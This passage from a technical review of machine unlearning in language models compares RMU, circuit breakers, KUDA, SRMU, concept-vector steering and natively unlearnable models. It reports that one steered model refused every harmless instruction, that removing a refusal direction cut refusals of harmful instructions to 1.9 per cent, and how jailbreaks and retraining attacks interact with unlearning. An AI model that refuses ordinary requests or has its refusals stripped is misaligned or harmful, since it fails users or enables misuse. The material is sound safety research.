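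RMU draws each entry of the random vector $u$ from between 0 and 1 and then rescales the vector. Because no entry is negative, independent draws of $u$ point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two draws is about 0.75, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. This is because the average product of two such entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions drawn evenly from all possible ones would have a cosine near 0.

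In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, researchers usually steer layer 7. Training changes only feed-forward weights in that layer and the two before it. The layers from 8 onwards keep their original weights, so they retain whatever they had learned about the subject.

### A forget prompt inside the altered model

Suppose someone asks the altered model a question about virology of the kind the forget set covers. The first four layers process it as before. In layers 5 to 7, the altered feed-forward blocks add vectors that cancel much of what the activations contained and leave something close to $c\,u$. This happens at every position in the text, because the training loss covers every token. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* idealises the result as

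$$h(x) = c\,u + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small random error whose entries have variance $\eta$.

From layer 8 on, the attention blocks receive almost no information about the input. An attention block takes a weighted average of vectors computed from earlier positions, and if those vectors are all the same, the average is the same whatever the weights. Two quite different questions therefore reach the later layers as nearly the same vector, repeated once per token.

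The effect on the logits follows from a first-order approximation. Let $g$ be the function that the later layers compute, $J$ its matrix of derivatives at $c\,u$, and $W$ the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. Then

$$\text{logits} \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon.$$

The first part is identical for every forget prompt, and the second is noise with covariance $\eta\,W J J^{\top} W^{\top}$. The prompt can influence the prediction only through whatever information about it remains in $\epsilon$.

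*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* concludes that the model has low confidence in its tokens and so writes wrong or nonsensical answers. The derivation shows that the prediction hardly depends on the prompt, but this doesn't establish low confidence, because the logits in the fixed part $W g(c\,u)$ need not be nearly equal. If one were far above the rest, the model would repeat a single token with high confidence. The paper also argues that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, since the variance of $c\,u$ grows with $c^2$. But this variance is over different draws of $u$, and RMU draws $u$ only once. A better reason to expect garbled text is that the later layers were never trained on activations like $c\,u$.

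On four-choice questions, the same collapse reduces the model to guessing. If every question produces similar activations from layer 8 on, the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D barely change from question to question and are mostly unrelated to the right answer.

The paper uses a similar argument to explain why RMU resists automated jailbreaks. These attacks change a prompt token by token, using the model's gradients to find changes that make a forbidden answer more likely. When every version of the prompt ends up near the same vector, the gradients are little help in finding those changes. Further training can still bring the knowledge back if the attacker is able to train the model.

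### Early results on WMDP

The aim is to lower accuracy on WMDP to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, without losing general ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is the usual test of general ability. Chen and colleagues reran RMU on Zephyr-7B and compared it with three older methods, whose scores they took from earlier work. LLMU builds on gradient ascent, SCRUB trains a student model to give different outputs from a teacher model on the forget set, and SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. All figures are percentages.

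| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |

The table shows why RMU became the standard method for hazardous knowledge. LLMU lowered the biology score by 5 points and the MMLU score by nearly 14, while RMU lowered biology by 36 points and MMLU by fewer than 2. These results are from a 2023 model with seven billion weights, and MMLU averages over so many subjects that damage to only one or two of them barely changes the score.

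Li and colleagues expected the method to damage some of the model's knowledge of topics closely related to the target. Much scientific knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, especially in cybersecurity, so they suggested offering the altered model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### Why the scale and the layer matter

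RMU works well at layer 7 but less well in the middle and later layers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* traces this to the fixed scale $c$. When the norm of the activations on forget text is larger than $c$, the forget loss fails to converge. The norm tends to grow as successive blocks add to the activations, so a value of $c$ that suits an early layer can be too small for a late one.

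The later parts of the model also tolerate more noise. The paper measures this by adding a noise vector $\xi$ to an activation $h$ and computing the relative change in a later layer's output:

$$\Phi = \frac{\|g(h + \xi) - g(h)\|^2}{\|g(h)\|^2}.$$

In Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, $\Phi$ falls with depth. A deeper layer therefore needs a larger disturbance for the same effect on the output.

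A derivation in the paper relates the best scale to the direction of the activations. Let $\hat h$ be the average activation on forget text. If one replaces the later layers by their linear approximation $J$, the value of $c$ that minimises the relative change in output is

$$c = \frac{\|J(\hat h - \epsilon)\|}{\|J u\|}\,\cos\big(J u,\ J(\hat h - \epsilon)\big).$$

The paper infers that a larger $c$ goes with closer alignment between the forget activations and $u$. It starts from a minimal change in output, which is odd because the steered activation would then affect later layers as similarly to the original as possible, and a forgetting method is meant to do the opposite. The measurements of $\Phi$ and of the failure to converge are better evidence.

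Adaptive RMU, the paper's remedy, lets the scale follow the length of the original activation. The steering target becomes

$$\beta\,\|h_0(x)\|\,u,$$

with $\beta$ fixed in advance. Suppose activations have length 5 in an early layer and 40 in a late one. A fixed $c$ of 20 is four times the first length but only half the second, whereas a $\beta$ of 4 gives targets of length 20 and 160. The change makes unlearning effective at most layers and costs no extra computation. In Chen and colleagues' rerun, adaptive RMU forgot slightly more than RMU and lost about 2 more points on MMLU. Both remain standard points of comparison, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

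### Steering away from the original activation

RMU and adaptive RMU push all forget activations in one chosen direction. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) asks only that an activation leave its original direction. The forget loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x), h_0(x))\big), \qquad \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

and the retain loss is the distance $\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|$ on retain text. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two.

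The forget loss starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, after which it has no further effect. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to any given vector, so the loss doesn't determine which direction the activation takes, and it can differ between prompts. The explanation for RMU, that later layers receive the same vector every time, may therefore not apply here. The output still breaks down, presumably because the later layers can't use activations so different from the ones they were trained on.

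The loss also ignores length, yet the circuit-breaker paper finds that the altered activations often become dramatically longer. One possible reason is that lengthening is an easy way to lower a cosine. Adding a vector of length $k$ at right angles to $h_0$ gives

$$\cos = \frac{\|h_0\|}{\sqrt{\|h_0\|^2 + k^2}},$$

which is about 0.1 when the added vector is ten times as long as the original. The original activation would then still be there in full, under a much larger one. The shift is big enough for direct inspection of the activations to reveal it.

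Circuit breakers are meant to stop harmful output, regardless of what the model knows. To test this, the researchers began the model's reply with the opening words of instructions for building a bomb, then compared its activations with those of the original model. A model trained only to refuse can fail this test because the reply is already past the point where a refusal would normally come. The researchers also tried a run-time filter, a separate detector that reads the unchanged model's activations and halts harmful replies.

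Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, also push activations away from their original direction. Their forget loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(1 - \cos(h(x), h_0(x)))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

They describe the aim as moving the cosine from 1 to 0 (a right angle), but unlike the circuit-breaker loss, this loss keeps pushing the cosine down after it reaches 0. With $\beta = 1$, the push at 0 is still about half as strong as it was at the start, so training can turn the activation towards the opposite direction.

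The bigger changes in KUDA are which weights it alters and how it alters them. Fang and colleagues choose the layers by causal tracing. They add noise to the input until the model gets a fact wrong, restore one component's activation at a time, and record how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Feed-forward blocks that produce a large recovery are likely to store facts. The tracing is run once per model, on 1,000 factual statements, and the result is reused for all later requests. KUDA then changes only the last matrix of the feed-forward blocks in a few consecutive layers.

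KUDA removes the part of each training step that would most affect the model's outputs on retain text, instead of weighting the retain term. If an update $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix satisfies $x\,\Delta W = 0$ for every input $x$ the matrix receives on retain text, the matrix's outputs on that text don't change. Few updates satisfy this exactly, so KUDA allows changes along directions that contribute little to those inputs. On the MUSE news articles, the altered model scored 53.1 on questions about the retain set, against 55.0 for the original model. On questions about the forget set, it scored 0.3, while the retrained model scored 33.3. Fang and colleagues count any score below the retrained model's as complete forgetting, so their measure does not penalise over-forgetting.

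### Sparing features that other text needs

RMU's usual retain set, general encyclopaedia articles, has little in common with papers on virology. Chen and colleagues made the task harder by drawing the retain set from the same field as the forget set, so that the two sets shared about a fifth of their words in biology and more than a quarter in cybersecurity. With this harder retain set, RMU lowered biology accuracy only to 48.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent with the usual one, and MMLU accuracy fell to 51.9 per cent.

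Their own method, SRMU, steers some entries of the activation more than others. Let $v_f$ and $v_r$ be the average activations on forget and retain text. In the best of three versions, the importance of each entry is

$$I = \ln\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right),$$

with $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. SRMU rescales the importances so that the largest is 1, multiplies each by a random sign and by a scale $c$, and uses the result as the steering target. With the difficult retain set, SRMU lowered biology accuracy to 38.3 per cent, with MMLU at 52.5. This is still well above guessing, and in cybersecurity the advantage over adaptive RMU was less than a point.

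SRMU's loss can also change unimportant entries, although Chen and colleagues say the method confines the change to important ones. An entry with an importance near 0 has a target near 0, so training pushes it towards 0 instead of leaving it at its original value. The importances do seem to help, because without them MMLU fell from 57.1 to 51.7 even with the easy retain set. Replacing the random signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, as in RMU, lowered MMLU by only 0.4 points. But making every sign positive left MMLU at 28.8, close to guessing, so not every direction works.

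### Forget words as triggers

Training on forget texts ties the distortion to whatever sets those texts apart, often a few characteristic words. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested the effect of such words in harmless questions. They replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget texts. For most subjects this should make a question easier, since a virus is an obviously wrong answer to a question about contract law, for example.

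The altered models did much worse on the changed questions. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19.0 per cent with RMU, 30.2 per cent with adaptive RMU and 20.8 per cent with a variant that adds a random vector to the original activation. It fell by 43.3 per cent on average, and by up to 58.4 per cent, with six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO. Both kinds of method therefore have this problem, but it is less severe with representation distortion.

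Huu-Tien and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants training examples that tie a trigger phrase to some chosen behaviour. In RMU, the forget texts correspond to the planted examples, and the behaviour is an activation near $c\,u$. The retain term counters this only for the words it covers. General encyclopaedia articles seldom mention specialist virology terms, so the loss rarely penalises distorted activations on those terms. Attention can then carry the distorted vector to later positions, including the one where the model chooses its answer.

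This also explains a drawback of strong steering. Suppose a forget word in a harmless question adds random noise with variance $\eta$ to the activations. To first order, the output then changes by a random amount with covariance $\eta\,J^{\top} J$, where $J$ now holds the derivatives of the output at the undisturbed activation. Longer steering targets make the noise larger. When Huu-Tien and colleagues steered layer 7 and raised $c$ or $\beta$, accuracy on the changed questions fell, as this predicts. Adaptive RMU makes later layers usable by raising the scale, which improves forgetting but also makes forget words in harmless questions do more damage. Huu-Tien and colleagues recommend steering early layers, where a small scale is enough.

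Their remedy is random noise augmentation. During training, it adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the frozen model's activation on each retain text, so that the retain term for RMU becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\|h(x) - (h_0(x) + \delta)\|^2.$$

Adding noise is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances around ordinary activations. It needs no extra passes through the model. The table shows how much accuracy each method lost on the changed questions and how much of that accuracy the noise restored.

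| Method | Accuracy lost (%) | Share of loss restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0 | 34.2 |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2 | 81.7 |
| Random vector added to the original activation | 20.8 | 83.2 |
| Average of six preference methods | 43.3 | 51.7 |

With the noise, adaptive RMU loses about 5.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for RMU, though too much noise undoes this benefit. Accuracy on WMDP and on unchanged MMLU questions stays about the same, and most scores on eight other tests of reasoning and truthfulness change by less than a point.

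The theory behind the remedy is weaker than the results. Huu-Tien and colleagues derive the probability that the noise-trained model cancels a forget word's effect:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g_{\text{word}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right].$$

Here $\nu$ is the variance of the training noise, and $g_{\text{word}}$ and $g$ are the loss gradients with and without the forget word. If the two variances are equal and the gradients have the same length, $P$ is about 0.35. More training noise raises $P$, but never above one half.

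The derivation also assumes that training leaves the model's own activations randomised, but the RMU loss gives no reason to expect that. The noise averages zero, so the noisy retain term equals the original plus a constant on average, and both have the same minimum. Any benefit for RMU has to come from how the noise disturbs individual training steps, which may well be a real effect but isn't one the theorem describes.

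### The steering target decides what replaces the answer

Researchers using RMU mostly treated the steering target as a source of noise. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced it with vectors that represent concepts. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept such as truthfulness or refusal as a direction in its activation space.

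To find the direction, they collect the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, for example true and false answers, and train a simple linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, are the concept vector $v$. The new forget loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\|h(x) - (h_0(x) + c\,v)\|^2,$$

and the retain term is the same as in RMU.

The table gives four results as percentages. The third and fourth columns compare using a random vector as $v$ with using a concept vector. The last column shows WMDP accuracy with the concept vector, down from 54.4 for the original Zephyr-7B and 58.7 for the original Llama-3-8B.

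| Behaviour | Original model | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions (Zephyr-7B) | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 28.2 |
| Negative film reviews labelled positive (Zephyr-7B) | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 26.5 |
| Harmless instructions refused (Llama-3-8B) | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 31.8 |
| Capitals given for a country's name, with no instruction (Zephyr-7B) | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 27.4 |

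A concept vector therefore removes about as much WMDP accuracy as a random one and also changes the model's behaviour. None of the four behaviours relates to viruses or hacking, so the steering affected the model well beyond the forget set despite the retain term. MMLU scores barely reflect this change. The Llama model that refused every harmless instruction still scored 62.5, against 63.8 for the original. Steering towards more demanding abilities reduces general performance more. A vector taken from worked examples of maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths, tested without examples, from 10.1 to 47.2, but MMLU fell from 71.8 to 58.7 and WMDP only from 64.4 to 41.6.

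Unlike RMU, adding a vector keeps the original activation in the target, $h_0(x) + c\,v$, so different forget prompts still have different targets. Random vectors worked just as well here, and lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy to about 26 per cent. The cosine between new and original activations on WMDP was 0.11. If the added vector is at right angles to the original activation, it must be about nine times as long, and the original activation would be only a small part of what later layers receive. It seems enough, then, for distortion to make the differences between forget prompts small relative to the added vector, whereas the analysis of RMU assumed that it had to make the prompts identical. According to Huu-Tien and colleagues, Li and colleagues had already suggested that RMU's effect may come from lengthening the activations rather than from any particular direction.

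The vector must stay the same throughout training, though. When Huu-Tien and colleagues drew a new random vector at every step, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1 and the cosine stayed at 0.98. Over many steps the vectors average out to zero, so the activation that best fits all the targets is the original one.

Training is also necessary. Adding a concept vector at run time, without changing any weights, altered the model's truthfulness, but WMDP accuracy either did not change or fell together with MMLU accuracy. A vector added at run time affects every prompt equally, whereas training teaches the model to add it mainly on forget text, although the refusal results show that the effect can still extend well beyond that text.

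Huu-Tien and colleagues also tried removing a direction from the forget activations. Removing a random direction hardly lowered WMDP accuracy, as expected, because a single random direction out of 4,096 holds very little of an activation. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama-3-8B's WMDP accuracy from 58.7 to 38.4 per cent, which would make the model look safer than the original on that test alone, but its refusals of harmful instructions also fell from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent.

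Huu-Tien and colleagues concede that their methods may only mask knowledge. Their results still suggest that garbled output comes from the choice of a meaningless target rather than from forgetting itself. Developers could instead choose a target that produces a refusal, or something closer to ordinary ignorance. *Beyond forgetting* cites work by Shen and colleagues that steers the model's activations on the data to be forgotten towards those it produces for questions about fictitious entities, so that it can't answer but still writes coherent sentences.

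## How a model that never saw the data answers

TOFU's retrained model answers questions about authors missing from its training data in complete, confident sentences, like its false reply about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents. Yuan and colleagues measured how much of the true answers' wording such replies reproduce. They used ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the true answer. The retrained model averaged 0.41 on the forget set, only slightly more than the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B scored before it had learned about any of the invented authors.

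The overlap that Yuan and colleagues call significant can arise with little knowledge of the data. The true answer about the parents has 21 words, if "Yun-Hwa" counts as two. The retrained model's answer shares eight of them in order: the three parts of the name, then "father", "a", "and", "her" and "mother". It therefore scores 0.38, even though both facts are wrong. Most of the shared words come from the question and the usual way of phrasing such an answer.

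The retrained model's confident tone probably comes largely from TOFU's training data. With 10 per cent of the authors in the forget set, the model trains on 3,600 questions about the other 180 authors, each paired with a direct answer, so it sees no examples of admitting ignorance. A chat model retrained on data that included such examples might decline more often, so the 74 per cent hallucination rate can't be assumed to hold for other retrained models.

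An unlearning method can also produce wrong answers of this kind. When asked to name an author born in Kuwait City, a model trained with NPO answered Fatima Al-Sabah, but the correct answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Yuan and colleagues point out that a person who had asked for deletion could not tell whether such an answer came from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary tendency to make things up.

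### How unsure a model is about invented facts

A model can write a confident sentence even when its predictions are uncertain, because it has to pick a token even when many are about equally likely. To see how uncertain a model is without the relevant knowledge, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 50 questions and answers about made-up facts. They compared the unaltered model's predictions at the knowledge tokens in these answers and in 50 real ones.

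The table gives their averages. The last column shows the values for a uniform prediction over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally probability is spread across tokens, from 0 when every token has the same probability to nearly 1 when a few tokens have almost all of it.

| Measure | Real facts | Invented facts | Uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
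| Entropy | 1.42 | 3.96 | 11.8 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.000008 |
| Probability of the top five tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.00004 |
| Gini coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Predictions about invented facts are much less certain than predictions about real ones, but still far from uniform. The average entropy is 1.42 for real facts, equivalent to an even guess among about 4 tokens, and 3.96 for invented facts, equivalent to an even guess among about 52. This increase is only a quarter of the distance from 1.42 to the maximum. Few individual invented facts could come close to the maximum, because their standard deviation is about 0.8, and even a fact three standard deviations above the average would have an entropy of about 6.5.

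The Gini coefficient of a model's next-word probabilities is nearly the same for real facts and invented ones, because almost all the probability lies on a tiny part of the vocabulary in both cases. A model can rule out most words without having learned the fact. After "was born in", for instance, the next word is very likely a place or a year, whoever the sentence is about.

These measurements support raising the entropy from 1.42 to about 4, but not to 11.8. In BLADE's clamped loss, a threshold $\tau$ of about 0.34 would stop the flattening when the entropy reaches its level on the invented facts.

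This is only indirect evidence about retraining, because the measurements come from one unaltered model and 50 invented facts. When a model is retrained without certain documents about a real person, the remaining data may include other facts about that person, which would narrow the possible answers and probably lower the entropy. Measuring TOFU's retrained models would give more direct evidence.

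### Image classifiers retrained without some of their images

Image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so the evidence on them is more direct. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) retrained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with one class left out. They then looked at how the network classified photographs from the missing class.

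The network mostly assigned these photographs to particular other classes rather than at random. Its internal map of the images placed many of them near the edge of another class's cluster, where predictions are uncertain. For example, a network trained without lorries may classify one as a car, but with less confidence than it would a real car. Its predictions on the missing class therefore had higher entropy than the original network's.

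Training with random labels raised the entropy well above the retrained network's level. The network trained this way still labelled 10.4 per cent of the forget images correctly, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. The retrained network labelled none of them correctly, because the missing class is never the right answer during retraining and training therefore lowers its probability on every image.

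Chen, Gao and colleagues tried to imitate the retrained network by giving each forget image the wrong label that suits it best. Their method, Boundary Shrink, has three steps:

1. Change the image $x$ in the direction that most increases the original network's loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change.
2. Record which class the original network assigns to $x'$.
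3. Train the network to give that label to the unchanged image $x$.

The resulting entropies were closer to the retrained network's than those from random labels were, and accuracy on the forget images fell to 5.9 per cent. The method still uses no retrained network in training. It gets closer because it reproduces the tendency of retrained networks to confuse an unfamiliar image with its nearest neighbours.

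Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, also compared entropies on a missing CIFAR-10 class. Their method, JiT, trains the network so that its output on a forget image $x$ changes little when random noise $\xi$ alters the image. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\frac{\|f(x) - f(x+\xi)\|}{\|\xi\|}\right],$$

where $f$ is the network's output. Retraining and JiT both raised the entropy on the missing class, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two at the 10 per cent level. That is a good match, though it covers one class and a network with only two convolutional layers.

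#### The answer depends on what else is in the data

A retrained classifier's zero accuracy on a class missing from its training data is a special case. Foster and colleagues also removed part of a class, and then images drawn at random from all classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the forget images for a vision transformer, which is a transformer that processes images. The random-label method is the one from *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, followed by ordinary training on retained images to repair the damage.

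| Images removed | Original | Retrained | Random labels | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the class "rocket", out of 100 classes | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| All rockets within a broader class of vehicles, out of 20 classes | 94.5 | 22.3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 100 random images, out of 10 classes | 100.0 | 98.8 | 73.5 | 10 |

When "rocket" is a class of its own, the retrained network never learns that label and can't output it. When rockets are one kind of vehicle among several, it has trained on the other kinds, which is enough to classify 22 per cent of the rockets correctly. JiT lowered that figure to 0.0, which Foster and colleagues themselves call over-forgetting. On VGG, an older type of network, the retrained version scored 11.5 per cent. JiT averaged 19.3 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 18.3 across ten runs, so a single run's score could be far above or below the retrained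 network's.

A network retrained without 100 random images classifies 98.8 per cent of them correctly, about the same as its accuracy on test images (98.6 per cent), because both sets are unseen images of familiar things. Foster and colleagues give the example of a collection with a million black cats and a million white dogs. Deleting one cat hardly changes what a network learns, so successful unlearning should hardly change the network either. The researchers expect larger changes from deleting images that a network couldn't have classified from the rest of the data, such as unusual ones close to the boundary between two classes. The random-label method treats both kinds of image the same way, and it made the network fail on a quarter of the random images.

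Some researchers want a score of zero anyway. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish imitating a retrained model from reducing performance on the forget set as far as possible, and choose the second aim. In one experiment, they removed aquarium fish from a network that sorts photographs into 20 broad classes, one of which is fish. The network was supposed to keep recognising the four other kinds of fish in that class.

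Their method first raises the loss on aquarium fish while keeping the loss on unrelated classes constant. It then restores performance on the other fish, using only the part of each training step that doesn't affect the losses it must hold steady. Accuracy on the training images of aquarium fish fell to 0.00 per cent. On new test images, the network recognised 2.3 per cent of aquarium fish as fish, and 78.2 per cent of the other four kinds.

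A network trained only on the other four kinds of fish would probably classify some aquarium fish as fish, as the retrained network did with rockets. Random guessing would get 5 per cent right. A network that scores 2.3 per cent on aquarium fish and 78.2 per cent on other fish must be able to tell the two apart and avoid the correct label for aquarium fish. In that sense, it still carries information about them.

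Zero is a more natural target when the forget set consists of mistakes. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a text classifier on data that labelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. They then tried to make it classify those sentences as toxic without changing its classifications of harmless sentences about the same group. The share of toxic training sentences it classified as normal fell from 85.1 to 12.0 per cent. Retraining without the mislabelled sentences might correct fewer of these errors, because every remaining sentence about the group would be labelled "normal".

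### Facts that other documents also supply

Retained text can help a model answer questions about a forgotten fact, just as other vehicles help a network classify rockets. On the MUSE news collection, for instance, the retrained model scored 33.3 on questions about articles it had never seen. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) studied this for single facts by training models with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles.

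They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions, and GPT-5 supplied plausible wrong answers. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$ and a set $W$ of wrong answers, they computed a truth ratio:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the length of the answer and the exponents stop long answers from scoring worse than short ones. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1.

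Facts that appear in several articles are "shared", and a model trained without one of those articles can still learn them from the others. A fact that appears in only one article is "unique" if a model trained without that article has a truth ratio below 1 on it, and "inferred" if the ratio is above 1. For example, Wikipedia might mention a minor Portuguese footballer's birthplace in only one article. A model trained without that article could still favour Lisbon over Oslo because it has learned that the player is Portuguese.

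A truth ratio above 1 is a fairly weak test of whether a model knows a fact. Suppose the wrong answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04, and the right answer has 0.20. The ratio is about 1.5, so the fact counts as known even though one wrong answer is more probable than the right one. Some inferred facts may therefore be lucky guesses. They still matter when the retrained model is the standard, because an unlearned model that always fails on such facts differs from the retrained one.

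#### Turning off one article's contribution

Ghosal and colleagues then asked whether a single model could forget one article and keep what it had learned from the rest. Before training, they designed a model for this purpose, called a NULL (natively unlearnable language model). It differs from a standard model only in its feed-forward blocks. Each block has 500 shared neurons that are active on all text, plus a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picks the 100 sink neurons that the article uses. Two articles share only about one sink neuron on average.

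The division of facts between the shared neurons and the sinks comes about during training, so nobody has to mark which facts belong in the sinks. When the model trains on a fact that appears in only one article, both the shared neurons and that article's sinks start to learn it. Updates from every other article interfere with the fact in the shared neurons, but the sinks receive far fewer of these updates and so learn it first. Once the sinks predict the fact well, it adds little to the loss, so training does little to store it in the shared neurons, and whatever they had stored fades as training continues. The shared neurons retain facts that many articles repeat, because each repetition reinforces those facts.

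To unlearn an article, the developer stops using its sinks. In the tests, the model used the sinks of the most similar other article instead. Truth ratios hardly changed for shared facts, but fell towards zero for most facts found only in the target article. The ratios that stayed high were for the inferred facts that a model trained without the article could also predict.

The retrained model's results on unique and inferred facts follow from the definitions, since its truth ratios determined which group each fact belonged to. The NULL's agreement with those results is informative because the NULL was trained on the article and its scores were not used to sort the facts. This agreement also makes luck a less likely explanation for the inferred facts, though two models with similar training might make some of the same lucky guesses.

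Gradient ascent and NPO did not reproduce this pattern. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with either method on a target article, truth ratios fell about as fast for facts in similar articles as for facts in the target. A retrained model would have kept the facts from the similar articles.

In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the NULL also resisted further training meant to restore what it had lost, while the same attack reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps. The design doesn't noticeably lower scores on general language tests, but developers have to adopt it before training, so they can't apply it to existing models.

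A NULL may still output a fact after the article containing it is turned off, because it removes articles rather than individual facts. This is correct behaviour if the goal is to match a retrained model. Removing the fact itself would require finding and turning off every article that supports it, and the model might still infer it from the remaining articles.

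## Why an uninformative model is not a retrained one

When Ghosal and colleagues turn off one article in their model, the model keeps the facts that other articles supply. Flattening and representation distortion make no such exception. Their goal is a model that is uninformative on a forget prompt, whether or not the retained data answer it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that neither family does what "unlearning" ought to mean. Spelled out, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

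1. On any prompt, a retrained model predicts whatever the retained data support.
2. Flattening and distortion aim at a target that the developer fixes without regard to the retained data.
3. So an uninformative model agrees with a retrained one only where the retained data support nothing.

Suppose two developers must remove the same newspaper article, and only the first has other reports of the event in the retain set. Their retrained models will answer questions about the event differently, so a target that doesn't depend on the retain set can't be right for both. Neither the uniform distribution nor RMU's steering target, which is a random vector, depends on the retain set.

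The second premise needs a qualification, because these methods also have a retain term, which uses the retained data. But that term applies only to retain examples and doesn't specify what the model should predict on a forget prompt, so any influence it has on those predictions is a side effect. When some retain texts retaught the model hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues treated this as a problem, although some of that relearning would have been correct if the goal were to match a retrained model.

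The retained data almost always give a retrained model some basis for predicting the removed text. A phone number is about as hard to guess as a fact can be, but a model that never saw the number can still predict that it consists of digits. If each digit is one token, the model's entropy at each position is about $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, far below the 11.8 nats of a uniform prediction over Llama 3's vocabulary.

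An uninformative model can do worse than a retrained one on the forget set and still keep abilities that the retrained one would never have gained. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model and must now remove them. If the solutions improved the model's general reasoning, a retrained model would lack that improvement. An uninformative model would output noise on the questions in the forget set but could still be better at all other mathematics. Poisoned data raise the same problem. If an attacker plants examples that make a model misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears, making the model uninformative on those examples may not stop the trigger from working on other inputs.

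### A worked example

In TOFU, the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer. Suppose a model has to continue "Her father was a", and only eight professions are possible, each a single token. The probabilities below are made up. The retrained model has no information about this author, so it relies on what it has learned about fathers in general.

| Next token | Retrained model | Original model | Fully flattened model |
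|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| doctor | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| engineer | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.000008 |
| lawyer | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| farmer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| painter | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| pilot | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| judge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| 128,248 other tokens together | 0 | 0 | 0.99994 |

The retrained model's entropy is 1.70. Its divergence from the original model is

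$$0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.01} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.01} + 0.15 \ln\frac{0.15}{0.93} + \dots \approx 2.2.$$

Most of this comes from "teacher" and "doctor", which the retrained model considers likely and the original model all but rules out. For the flattened model, the divergence is $\ln V$ minus the retrained model's entropy:

$$11.76 - 1.70 \approx 10.1.$$

By this measure, the flattened model is more than four times as far from the retrained model as the original model was. The original model is wrong about which profession is likely, but it still predicts a profession. The flattened model gives the eight professions a combined probability of 0.00006, so it will almost certainly continue the sentence with something a retrained model would almost never write.

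### The ranking depends on the distance

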